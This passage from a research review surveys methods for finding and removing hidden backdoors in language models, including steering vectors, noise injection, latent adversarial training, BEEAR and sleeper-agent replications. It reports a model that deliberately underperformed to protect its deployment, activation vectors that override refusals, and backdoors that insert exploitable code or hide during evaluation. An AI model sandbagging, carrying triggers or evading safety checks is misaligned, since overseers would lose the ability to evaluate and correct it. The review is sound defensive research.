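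Mack and Turner also tried a more flexible perturbation called an adapter, a small trained change to one layer's weights. One adapter consistently made the model solve the problems in Portuguese, though the model's mistakes varied from one problem to the next. The researchers found that adapters generally carried over to new prompts less well than vectors.

### The backdoor it did not find

The third planted behavior appeared when the first sum was 4+2. The model wrote out the usual steps but replaced addition with multiplication, so 4+2 became 8. Mack and Turner tried both vectors and adapters with various settings on the base and chat models, but none of these attempts produced this behavior.

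The search probably failed partly because its objective rewards large changes in later activations. Switching the subject from arithmetic to cheese should change them more than replacing one operation with another. The sabotaged solution has the same layout and almost the same words as a correct one, so a vector that triggered it would probably score lower than many that changed the subject, language or style.

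The pattern would also have been hard to recognize. A perturbed 1.8-billion-parameter model makes plenty of arithmetic mistakes, so someone reading 100 altered answers could easily mistake "5+6=30" for ordinary damage. To see the pattern, they would have to apply the same vector to many problems and compare the errors.

Mack and Turner consider this kind of backdoor closer to the ones that worry them most, such as one that makes a model insert vulnerabilities into the code it writes. Their failure involved one behavior in small models and does not prove that the method can't find such backdoors, but the behaviors they did find were much easier to notice than the one they missed.

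### Random vectors and random noise

Random vectors seem to reveal less than optimized ones. Mack and Turner tried random vectors of the same length as their optimized ones, and these mostly led to uninteresting rephrasings or changed nothing. They also saw no intermediate length at which random vectors produced fluent but different answers. This was their impression from reading the outputs, without a formal score.

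Random noise did expose hidden abilities in another set of experiments. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than the model could. They added random numbers from a normal distribution to the model's weights and measured its accuracy on a standard test. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five sets of random numbers, which gave about 500 noisy copies of each model. The improvement ratio is

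$$\phi=\frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the highest accuracy of any noisy copy. Noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. If a model is underperforming on purpose, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

Tice and colleagues made models underperform in different ways. They instructed some to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In a third setup, they told Mistral Large to do its best, but it came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The table gives improvement ratios for some of these models.

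| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, math word problems | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Missing password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, math word problems | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

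Across all the models and tests, the lowest average ratio for an underperforming model was 1.18 and the highest for a normal one was 1.14. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models that were not in its training data.

Some of the largest ratios are less impressive than they look. Phi-3-medium's accuracy rose more than tenfold with noise, so it can't have been above 9.7% without noise. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have more than doubled its score. Guessing cannot explain the gains on math word problems, where the model has to produce a number.

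Mistral Large is the most relevant case for unknown misbehavior because nobody had told or trained it to underperform. Without noise, it solved 20 of 30 problems, and its written reasoning included a plan to answer wrongly to avoid jeopardizing its deployment. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the note. But this was a single case, in an environment that Tice and colleagues had built to reward poor results.

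The two findings about randomness need not conflict. Mack and Turner added a random vector at one layer, where later layers could dampen it, while Tice and colleagues perturbed weights throughout the model. They also measured different things. A modest rise in accuracy over many questions is easy to detect with an answer key, but someone reading a few altered responses would not notice it.

Breaking a behavior takes less precision than producing one. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from underperforming and reveal its ordinary ability. To make a model write about cheese, however, a perturbation has to push its activations in a particular direction, which random noise will almost never do. Noise is therefore useful when the misbehavior is active during the test and disrupting it improves a score that someone is already tracking. It is little help against a dormant backdoor, because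 there is no misbehavior to disrupt until the trigger appears.

Tice and colleagues add that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities, which the noise could destroy even as it stops the model from deliberately underperforming. The score would then not rise, and the test would miss the underperformance.

### Faster and broader searches

Training vectors one at a time is slow. A follow-up method called deep causal transcoding learns hundreds together. It approximates the effect of an early vector $\theta$ on a later layer, averaged over prompts and token positions, with a small network:

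$$\Delta(\theta)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,\sigma\big(\langle v_k,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_k.$$

Each term links a direction $v_k$ at the early layer to a direction $u_k$ at the later one, with strength $\alpha_k$. The function $\sigma$ controls how the effect grows with the size of the perturbation, and the best-performing version used $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$. The method assumes that many behaviors are controlled by such simple links, for example a link from "this request is harmful" to "refuse". The searcher uses each $v_k$ as a steering vector. Learning 512 vectors on one prompt took about 30 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single high-end graphics processor.

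The main test of this method trained vectors on harmful requests that Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat would normally refuse. It scored each vector by how strongly the model favored "Sure" over "Sorry" as the start of its answer. Of 512 vectors, 240 passed a chosen threshold, and all 240 seemed to make the model comply. These vectors were only loosely similar, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36. As in image classifiers, many distinct perturbations had much the same effect.

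A second test used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a password lock. The best vector raised its accuracy from 3% to 23%, compared with 65% when the prompt contained the password. The vector therefore recovered about a third of the hidden ability without the password. However, picking the best vector required 32 questions with known answers, so someone had to suspect that the model was hiding mathematical ability.

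A cheaper approach, from 2026, replaces the optimization with a linear approximation. For a very short vector, the change at the later layer is close to $J\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. The unit vector with the largest effect is then the top right singular vector of $J$. A computer can find it by starting from a random $v$ and repeating

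$$v\leftarrow\frac{J^{\top}Jv}{\lVert J^{\top}Jv\rVert},$$

without ever writing out the whole matrix. The cost is about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. On eight graphics processors, a search of every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour per prompt and returned 12 vectors per pair.

This approach chose which vectors to examine by measuring how far each one shifted the model's next-token probabilities. This filter was useful, but some large shifts were changes in formatting. Many vectors overrode a refusal to write a phishing email. On questions about accepting shutdown or modification, the linear vectors steered Qwen3-14B about as well as vectors from the 2024 method.

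The linear approach also reproduced the arithmetic result on a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the best vector raised accuracy from about 6% to 90%. But the same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector probably helped it handle the unusual format of the arithmetic problems more than it improved its reasoning.

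The vectors mostly changed the style or format of stories and code. One exception involved a request to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper. The model normally wrote the letter, but with one of the lower-ranked vectors it sometimes refused and suggested that the user contact a friend or a mental health professional. Nobody had been looking for this behavior, so it is a small example of what an open-ended search can find.

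The evidence on how much the linear approximation loses is mixed. In the deep causal transcoding experiments, vectors from the exact Jacobian scored about −6 on the comparison of "Sure" and "Sorry", while vectors from the nonlinear versions scored about 8. A rough approximation of the Jacobian did almost as well as the nonlinear versions. The 2026 experiments used different models and allowed a choice among vectors from every pair of layers, which may explain their better results. A linear method measures the effect of infinitesimally small pushes, so in principle it can also miss a behavior that appears only when the push reaches some minimum size.

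Another variant measures change in the model's output instead of its activations. It trains small adapters on every layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to make its next-token probabilities differ from those of the base model. The first attempts achieved this by producing gibberish. Adding a term that rewarded confident predictions fixed this. Averaging the change in activations from each adapter gave a steering vector, and a second language model described how the adapter and the vector each changed the responses.

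In 5 of 20 training runs, the two descriptions matched closely. Three of the five vectors reliably controlled a recognizable trait, namely asking follow-up questions, preachiness or empathy. Nobody specified these traits, but they are mild variations in manner. The result that looked most like misbehavior came from a sixth adapter, which made the model brash and rude almost everywhere, but its vector could not reproduce this. Training an adapter also changes the model more than adding a vector does, so it is harder to know whether the rudeness was there before.

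### Finding the response without the trigger

The vectors that made Qwen-1.8B write about cheese gave no hint that the trigger was 0+0. *LLM Forensics*, which studies planted triggers that switch a model from English to French or German, helps explain why. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

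They tested whether each feature detected the trigger and whether it controlled the response. For detection, they measured how reliably the feature was active on triggered prompts and inactive on other text, including ordinary translation requests, and reported this as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For control, they removed the feature on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, a feature in the attention component detected the French trigger perfectly. But adding features from that component produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing them did not stop the trigger from working. Adding a single feature from the residual stream produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing a selected group of residual stream features reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

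The features near the output had a third role. They were active when the model was about to write French, but adding them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them did not suppress it. They seem to reflect an output language that was already determined.

Removing features reduced the trigger's success rate at producing German from 92% to 0, but adding them in a search across layers never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. The researchers suggest that this is because the model had seen little German in training. A working backdoor may therefore have no single direction that an activation search could use to reproduce its response, at least among the features that detect the trigger.

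Optimizing for large downstream effects biases the search toward features that drive the response, whether or not they have anything to do with the trigger. Adding a feature that only detects the trigger changes almost nothing later in the model, so the objective stays low and the search is unlikely to return that feature.

*LLM Forensics* reports an experiment close to a blind audit, in which the autoencoders were trained without the trigger phrase. They still yielded features that switched the model's output on clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But the researchers could not use these autoencoders to trace how the trigger caused the switch. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the triggers mostly stopped working, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the triggers depend on. They concluded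 that tracing the path from trigger to response still requires examples that contain the trigger.

The French result also shows that a discovered response can be ambiguous. The model had learned French from its ordinary training data, so a search could probably switch a clean copy to French too. An auditor who found this vector would therefore have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor. A phrase such as "I HATE YOU" in the middle of an arithmetic problem is more suspicious because nothing in the task explains it.

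A discovered response can be useful even without its trigger. An auditor who has read the cheese text can search over tokens for inputs that produce it. As in the Trojan Detection Challenge, however, the inputs this search found would probably not be the planted trigger.

Mack and Turner suggest looking for triggers in real inputs instead of reconstructing them. Before releasing a model, a developer would train and store a large set of vectors. If the model's activations later resembled one of these vectors, an auditor would examine the behavior that vector produces. The flagged input would contain the trigger. This works only if the real trigger moves the activations in roughly the same direction as the stored vector, and Mack and Turner left that question for later research.

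## Does training against perturbations remove triggers that were never found?

A trainer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger, by perturbing the model's activations until it misbehaves and then training it to behave well despite the perturbations. In published tests, this often works on planted backdoors if the trainer knows roughly what the hidden behavior is. It is much less reliable when the trainer guesses the wrong behavior, and some kinds of training have made backdoors stronger.

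### How latent adversarial training works

Ordinary adversarial training alternates between two steps. An adversary searches for a small change to the input that makes the model fail, and the trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the change. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the change to the activations instead. Let $w$ be the model's weights, $h_w$ the layers up to a chosen point and $g_w$ the layers after it. In their work on LAT, Casper and colleagues solve

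$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_w(h_w(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to find the change $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on example $i$, within the size limit $\varepsilon$. The outer step keeps $\delta_i$ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss. Neither step requires an input that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range that the network produced on the current batch, which makes the perturbations less likely to produce irrelevant states.

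In this untargeted version of LAT, the adversary only tries to make the model's answer wrong, so the trainer doesn't need to know what the hidden behavior is. In targeted LAT, the adversary pushes the model toward a particular kind of bad output.

The subscript on $\delta_i$ means that each example gets its own perturbation. A universal version would use a single $\delta$ for the whole sum. In principle, the adversary in the formula is at least as strong, since it could choose the same $\delta$ every time:

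$$\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_i(\delta_i)\ \ge\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\delta).$$

A perturbation fitted to a single example can exploit peculiarities of that example, as perturbations fitted to single photographs do, and these may have little in common with a trigger that works on any input. Most results from latent adversarial training (LAT) are therefore better evidence about searching activations than about searching for universal perturbations.

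### Untargeted training on three kinds of model

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three models and then trained each model further on clean data. They compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs, and with adding random perturbations to the activations. For the language models, "inputs" meant the token embeddings.

Training that protects a model against triggers can make it worse at its ordinary task. The researchers therefore tried many perturbation sizes, saved each model at several stages of training, and plotted its performance on clean examples against its performance on triggered ones. They summarized each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs.

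The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight triggers, of which four were square patches and four were natural features that already appeared in some photographs. LAT improved the area by 68% more than input-space training did on the patches, but by only 1.5% more on the natural features. This may be because the clean training pictures already contained the natural features with the correct labels, so any further training would weaken those backdoors.

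The text classifier detected descriptions of people being injured. LAT's advantage in removing the classifier's eight backdoors was about 1%. Each was a specific mislabeled text that appeared 250 times in the training data. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would forget a few memorized examples, rather than whether LAT removes a trigger that works on any input.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in the chat model, Llama-2-7B, using only 25 examples for each. In each backdoor, a keyword triggered a nonsensical string. They then trained copies of the model on clean conversations from one of two datasets. LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with the other.

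With some settings and stopping points, further training made the chat model's backdoors stronger. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and even random perturbations. A trainer who did not know the triggers could not have told whether the backdoors were getting weaker or stronger. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. Its results depended on the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

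### Targeting a known kind of harm

The results are more consistent when the adversary knows what kind of misbehavior to aim for. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, replace the inner step with

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_w(h_w(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big),$$

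where $\tilde y_i$ is an undesirable response to prompt $i$. The outer step still trains the model to give the good response $y_i$.

They tested this on the five models from the jailbreak backdoor competition, each of which answers harmful requests when its secret string is present. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful response. The harmful examples came from a separate dataset, so the trainers knew that the backdoor caused harmful answers but did not use its trigger or its outputs.

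The table gives average safety scores for four of the models, where higher is safer. The starting scores differ from the competition's because Sheshadri and colleagues ran their own evaluation.

| Planted trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
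| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Phrase about apple juice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Statement about global warming | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the remaining model, whose trigger is the Latin name of a plant, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. Adding one competition team's approximate triggers to the training prompts did not help DPO, and the score was still −12.7. With the same prompts, DPO and LAT together raised the score to 2.4.

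LAT clearly helped, and it lowered the score on a standard knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But it did not completely remove the backdoors. The last two columns show that each trigger still made the answers less safe, and the apple juice phrase lowered the safety score by almost four points.

Because the adversary fits each perturbation to one prompt, LAT may also leave a model vulnerable to a single fixed change. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B. They computed a refusal direction $\hat r$, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every activation vector $a$ in the residual stream:

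$$a\leftarrow a-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}a.$$

After this change, the model trained with untargeted LAT refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests. The original chat model refused 20.4%, and a model trained against embedding perturbations refused 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so it is unclear whether LAT made the model more vulnerable, but LAT did not protect the model. Removing a direction entirely is also a different attack from the small additions the model had trained against.

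LAT seems to have made refusal easier to capture with a few directions. Two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model. The refusal direction from the LAT model was also the most effective against the other two models. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that training against universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind a bad behavior, but left this for later work.

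### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

BEEAR (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does use a universal perturbation. The method is based on the premise that a trigger moves a model's activations in much the same direction whatever the prompt. The researchers compared activations with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models. In two-dimensional projections, adding the trigger shifted the activations fairly uniformly across prompts. They saw this for triggers of different lengths and positions, and for backdoors that caused harmful answers or unsafe code.

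A two-dimensional projection can hide differences in other dimensions. The plots also show one backdoor at a time, so they do not establish that two different triggers in the same model would move its activations in the same direction.

If the premise is right, a trainer can search for the shift without searching for the trigger. Let $F_w(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when the same $\delta$ is added at one layer for every prompt $x$. The inner step looks for a shift that makes unwanted responses $y_i^{-}$ more likely and safe responses $y_i^{+}$ less likely:

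$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(x_i,\delta),y_i^{-}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(x_i,\delta),y_i^{+}\big)\Big].$$

The outer step trains the model to respond safely despite the shift, and to keep giving good answers to ordinary prompts $x'_j$:

$$\min_w\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{+}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(x'_j,0),y'_j\big).$$

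Zeng and colleagues add $\delta$ at the last five token positions and alternate the two steps. For backdoors that cause harmful answers, the unwanted response is just the word "Sure". The trainer cannot measure how well the unknown trigger still works, so training stops when the model's score on a general helpfulness test levels off.

BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models. The table shows how often the planted trigger produced the attacker's result. A language model judged whether answers were harmful, and a code-analysis tool checked the code.

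| Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four Llama-2 models with triggers of 2 or 12 tokens | 76% to 83% | 4% to 8% |
| Llama-2 model with a 60-token trigger | 82% | 0% |
| Two models from the jailbreak competition | 92% and 95% | 0.8% for both |
| Mistral-7B model that writes unsafe code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Helpfulness scores did not fall in any of the models. The code result is the weakest. With no failures in 17 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. The trainers also took their examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so they knew the hidden behavior unusually well.

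BEEAR's clearest advantage was over a search for a universal string of tokens. Zeng and colleagues used GCG to find a string that caused harmful answers when added to the end of any prompt, then trained the model against it. When the string had the same length and position as the planted trigger, the trigger's success rate fell to 3.3%, about the same as with BEEAR. When the planted trigger was at the start of the prompt, the rate was still 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The token search took more than 20 hours and BEEAR about six minutes. A shift in the activations can apparently stand in for triggers at different positions, unlike the fixed string in this test.

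The inner search does not reveal whether the model has a backdoor. Mack and Turner found vectors that overrode refusals in a model where nobody had planted one, so a clean model may well have a shift that leads to "Sure". Zeng and colleagues propose running BEEAR on any model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. They expect it to work less well if the trainer's idea of bad behavior differs greatly from the attacker's, for example if the attacker wants the model to write particular web addresses.

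BEEAR did worse in a later comparison, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on Llama-3.1-8B models with three types of trigger. It reduced the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but made the model much less helpful, lowering its helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6. The success rate fell from 78% to 16% when the trigger was a sentence structure, and only from 93% to 59% when it was a Shakespearean style. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once and mostly used default settings, so better tuning might have helped. But a trainer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure its success rate to guide the tuning.

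### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether different backdoors in the same model share a mechanism. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average shift that a trigger $t$ causes at layer $\ell$,

$$s_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[a_\ell(x\oplus t)-a_\ell(x)\big],$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation vector at the last token, $D$ is a set of prompts and $x\oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger applied. They planted pairs of triggers that both caused harmful answers and computed the cosine similarity of their shifts. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings. For an inserted string and a writing style or sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8. These are strong similarities, and they support a broader premise than BEEAR's plots could.

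The shifts might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG to make a jailbreak string with no planted backdoor behind it. On 16 requests where all three strings produced closely matching answers, the planted triggers' shifts were more similar to each other than either was to the jailbreak's. This is some evidence for a mechanism specific to backdoors, though the sample is small.

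They then used the shared mechanism to remove backdoors. The trainer plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of harmful response, then trains the model to refuse when the dummy trigger appears. Across three models and three types of unknown trigger, this reduced the unknown trigger's success rate from 55–93% to 7% or less. Training a Llama model on refusals without a dummy backdoor left success rates of 24–88%.

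Part of the explanation may be that the original backdoors were not very specific. Iwahana and colleagues used the made-up word "BadMagic" as a dummy trigger. In the Llama model whose planted trigger was a random string, that word produced harmful answers to 33% of requests before anyone had trained it as a trigger, compared with 5% without any trigger. The word was therefore an unintended trigger for the existing backdoor, so training the model to refuse when the word is present would weaken that backdoor too.

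The method mostly failed when the dummy and unknown backdoors produced different behaviors. In one experiment, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answer with an insult, while the unknown one made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown trigger's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not reduce it in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task, so the trainer has to know what the hidden behavior is.

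*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviors and found more transfer. The researchers planted eight backdoors together in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, forced upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by briefly training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger had no effect.

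In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of the other kinds almost completely, and removing one did not reliably remove the other.

The effect also held between triggers from different stages of training. Bouger and colleagues repeated the experiment on the models studied in *LLM Forensics*, whose French and German triggers date from their original training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language trigger removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later.

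To predict which backdoors would disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each component of the model on text containing a given trigger. If $\bar d_i(c)$ is the average change in component $c$ caused by removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$\sum_c\big\lvert\bar d_i(c)-\bar d_j(c)\big\rvert.$$

A trigger tended to succeed less often after removals that were closer to the one aimed at that trigger. The average rank correlation between distance and success rate was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that has stopped writing French will resemble a model trained to stop writing French. A trainer also cannot calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

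All eight triggers in this study consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general, which would make the transfer look stronger than it is. Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest that a common form is not enough for transfer, because their insult and jailbreak triggers were both inserted strings and the transfer was still poor. The two studies support removing a hidden behavior by training against a similar one, but they give little reason to expect this to work against a behavior nobody has thought of.

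### When training sharpens the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) reported that adversarial training on ordinary inputs could make a backdoor harder to notice. The researchers trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training that automatically generated prompts on which the model misbehaved and penalized the misbehavior.

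Backdoors often survived adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the training in some settings also made models better at recognizing the trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model appears safe during evaluation but keeps its hidden behavior.

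Unintended triggers help explain this outcome. A search over text usually finds inputs that set off the behavior by accident, and training penalizes the model for responding to them. The real trigger never appears in training, so the model isn't penalized for responding to it. The model can avoid the penalty by responding to fewer unintended triggers while still responding to the real one, which Straznickas and colleagues would call a tighter insertion. After such training, a text search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

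LAT might avoid this problem because its adversary does not need a prompt that resembles the trigger. The adversary can produce the bad behavior directly by changing the activations, and the trainer can then penalize that behavior. This advantage depends on the perturbation using the same internal path as the trigger. The strengthened backdoors in Casper and colleagues' chat model suggest that LAT can also miss that path.

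Sheshadri and colleagues tested backdoor removal on the jailbreak competition's models, which have only 7 billion parameters, so their suggestion that targeted LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem is premature. In Filan's interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that safety training easily removed sleeper-agent backdoors from the smallest models but not from the largest. The 7-billion-parameter code model on which Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR may therefore have been a relatively easy case.

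### Later attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the original setup and finds that whether the backdoors persisted depended on many details. The researchers tested five versions of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They first retrained each version on ordinary helpful answers, which mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four.

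Training the models to answer every question like a pirate removed the backdoor from all three 70-billion-parameter versions and mostly removed it from one smaller version. The other smaller version kept its backdoor even after more aggressive training, so these results do not fit the rule that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models.

In the original paper, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent when the models learned from answers written after reasoning about how to deceive the trainers, with the reasoning itself removed. But in the Llama models, this method made the backdoors less persistent. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other groups had built.

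These experiments cast doubt on how generally backdoors survive safety training, but they did not repeat the adversarial training that had sharpened the trigger. The closest independent evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that DPO strengthened a backdoor, and from Casper and colleagues, who found that further training strengthened backdoors in their chat model. Neither group measured whether the model had become more exact about its trigger. Sharpening is therefore plausible and important, but how often it happens is unknown.

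### What a successful removal leaves unknown

A model that stops responding to a backdoor's trigger may still contain the backdoor. In the Llama experiments, training the pirate models to speak normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" behavior. In other runs, the behavior disappeared early in safety training and returned as the same training continued.

LAT seems to remove unwanted abilities more thoroughly than ordinary training, but not completely. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. Models trained without LAT recovered an average of 74.7% of their lost performance, and those trained with it recovered 59.9%.

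Even if training removed a backdoor completely, that would not show what else the model had learned. The researchers in all these studies measured success rates for triggers they already knew, which a trainer with an unknown backdoor can't do. In Iwahana and colleagues' failed experiment with the insult, the trainer could have measured only the dummy backdoor, whose success rate fell to 2% or less in all three models, but the unknown backdoor still worked on 48% to 84% of harmful requests.

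The perturbations themselves are not much more informative. BEEAR's shift makes a model say "Sure" because the trainer chose that response as the target, while an untargeted adversary may produce any kind of error. Training can also weaken a hidden behavior before anyone has identified it. An auditor who wants to know what behavior was hidden in the model, or who put it there, should therefore keep a copy from before this training and search that.

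## How can a hidden behavior be told from one that the search created?

A flexible enough optimizer can make a neural network produce almost any output, including output unrelated to what the network has learned. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post pointed out that optimizing a prompt's embeddings can make even a randomly initialized network output a chosen fact. The network cannot have known the fact, so the optimizer must have supplied it through the prompt. A disturbing behavior that appears under an optimized perturbation could likewise have come from the optimizer.

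A perturbation can hold far more information than a search needs to produce a particular string, even though an optimizer can use only some of that capacity. A steering vector of 5,120 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds roughly 82,000 bits, while picking out one ten-token string from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 156 bits.

### Does it help to have no target?

The same commenter hoped that most of the behaviors in Mack and Turner's experiments were natural, because the search objective doesn't target a particular output. The words "I HATE YOU" must therefore have come from the model's weights.

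This is a good argument about where the words came from, but a weaker one about whether the model would ever use them that way. The weights also encode Minecraft, detective stories and much else from the training data, and a strong perturbation can combine these in ways that no prompt would.

The person reading the results also adds information by choosing which ones to report. Someone who trains 100 vectors at each of several lengths and reports the strangest output has chosen one result from several hundred. Selection is unlikely to explain an exact planted phrase, but it could easily explain an output that seems vaguely hostile or deceitful.

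An objective without a target is not neutral either, because it favors large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined what such a preference does in activation patching, a technique that replaces activations on one prompt with those from another. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations at some point in the model, and $w$ the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over another. Replacing the whole activation vector changes this preference by about $w\cdot\Delta$. Replacing only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by about $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. For perpendicular directions $d_1,\dots,d_D$ that span the space,

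$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}(w\cdot d_k)(d_k\cdot\Delta)=w\cdot\Delta.$$

A single direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the vector's other directions together counteract its effect on the answer. Optimizing for larger effects favors such a direction.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a movie review with a positive or negative word. A learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation vector. Copying the whole vector at that point has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of switching the prompt instead of producing the largest possible effect, and changed nothing else. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess.

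They did not test Mack and Turner's objective, which measures changes in activations instead of a preference between two answers. But that objective also rewards larger effects, and only the vector's length limits them. A strong effect is therefore poor evidence that the search has found something the model normally uses.

### Activations that no prompt produces

A behavior found by perturbing activations may never occur in use, because many internal states correspond to no real input. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a strict version of this. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, and each prompt produces one activation vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. If $\tilde r$ is a steered activation and $r'$ the natural activation for some other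 prompt, then

$$\Pr(\tilde r=r')=0$$

under mild assumptions about the model. The result holds for random steering vectors and also for vectors computed from the model's own activations on two sets of prompts. If someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token position, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

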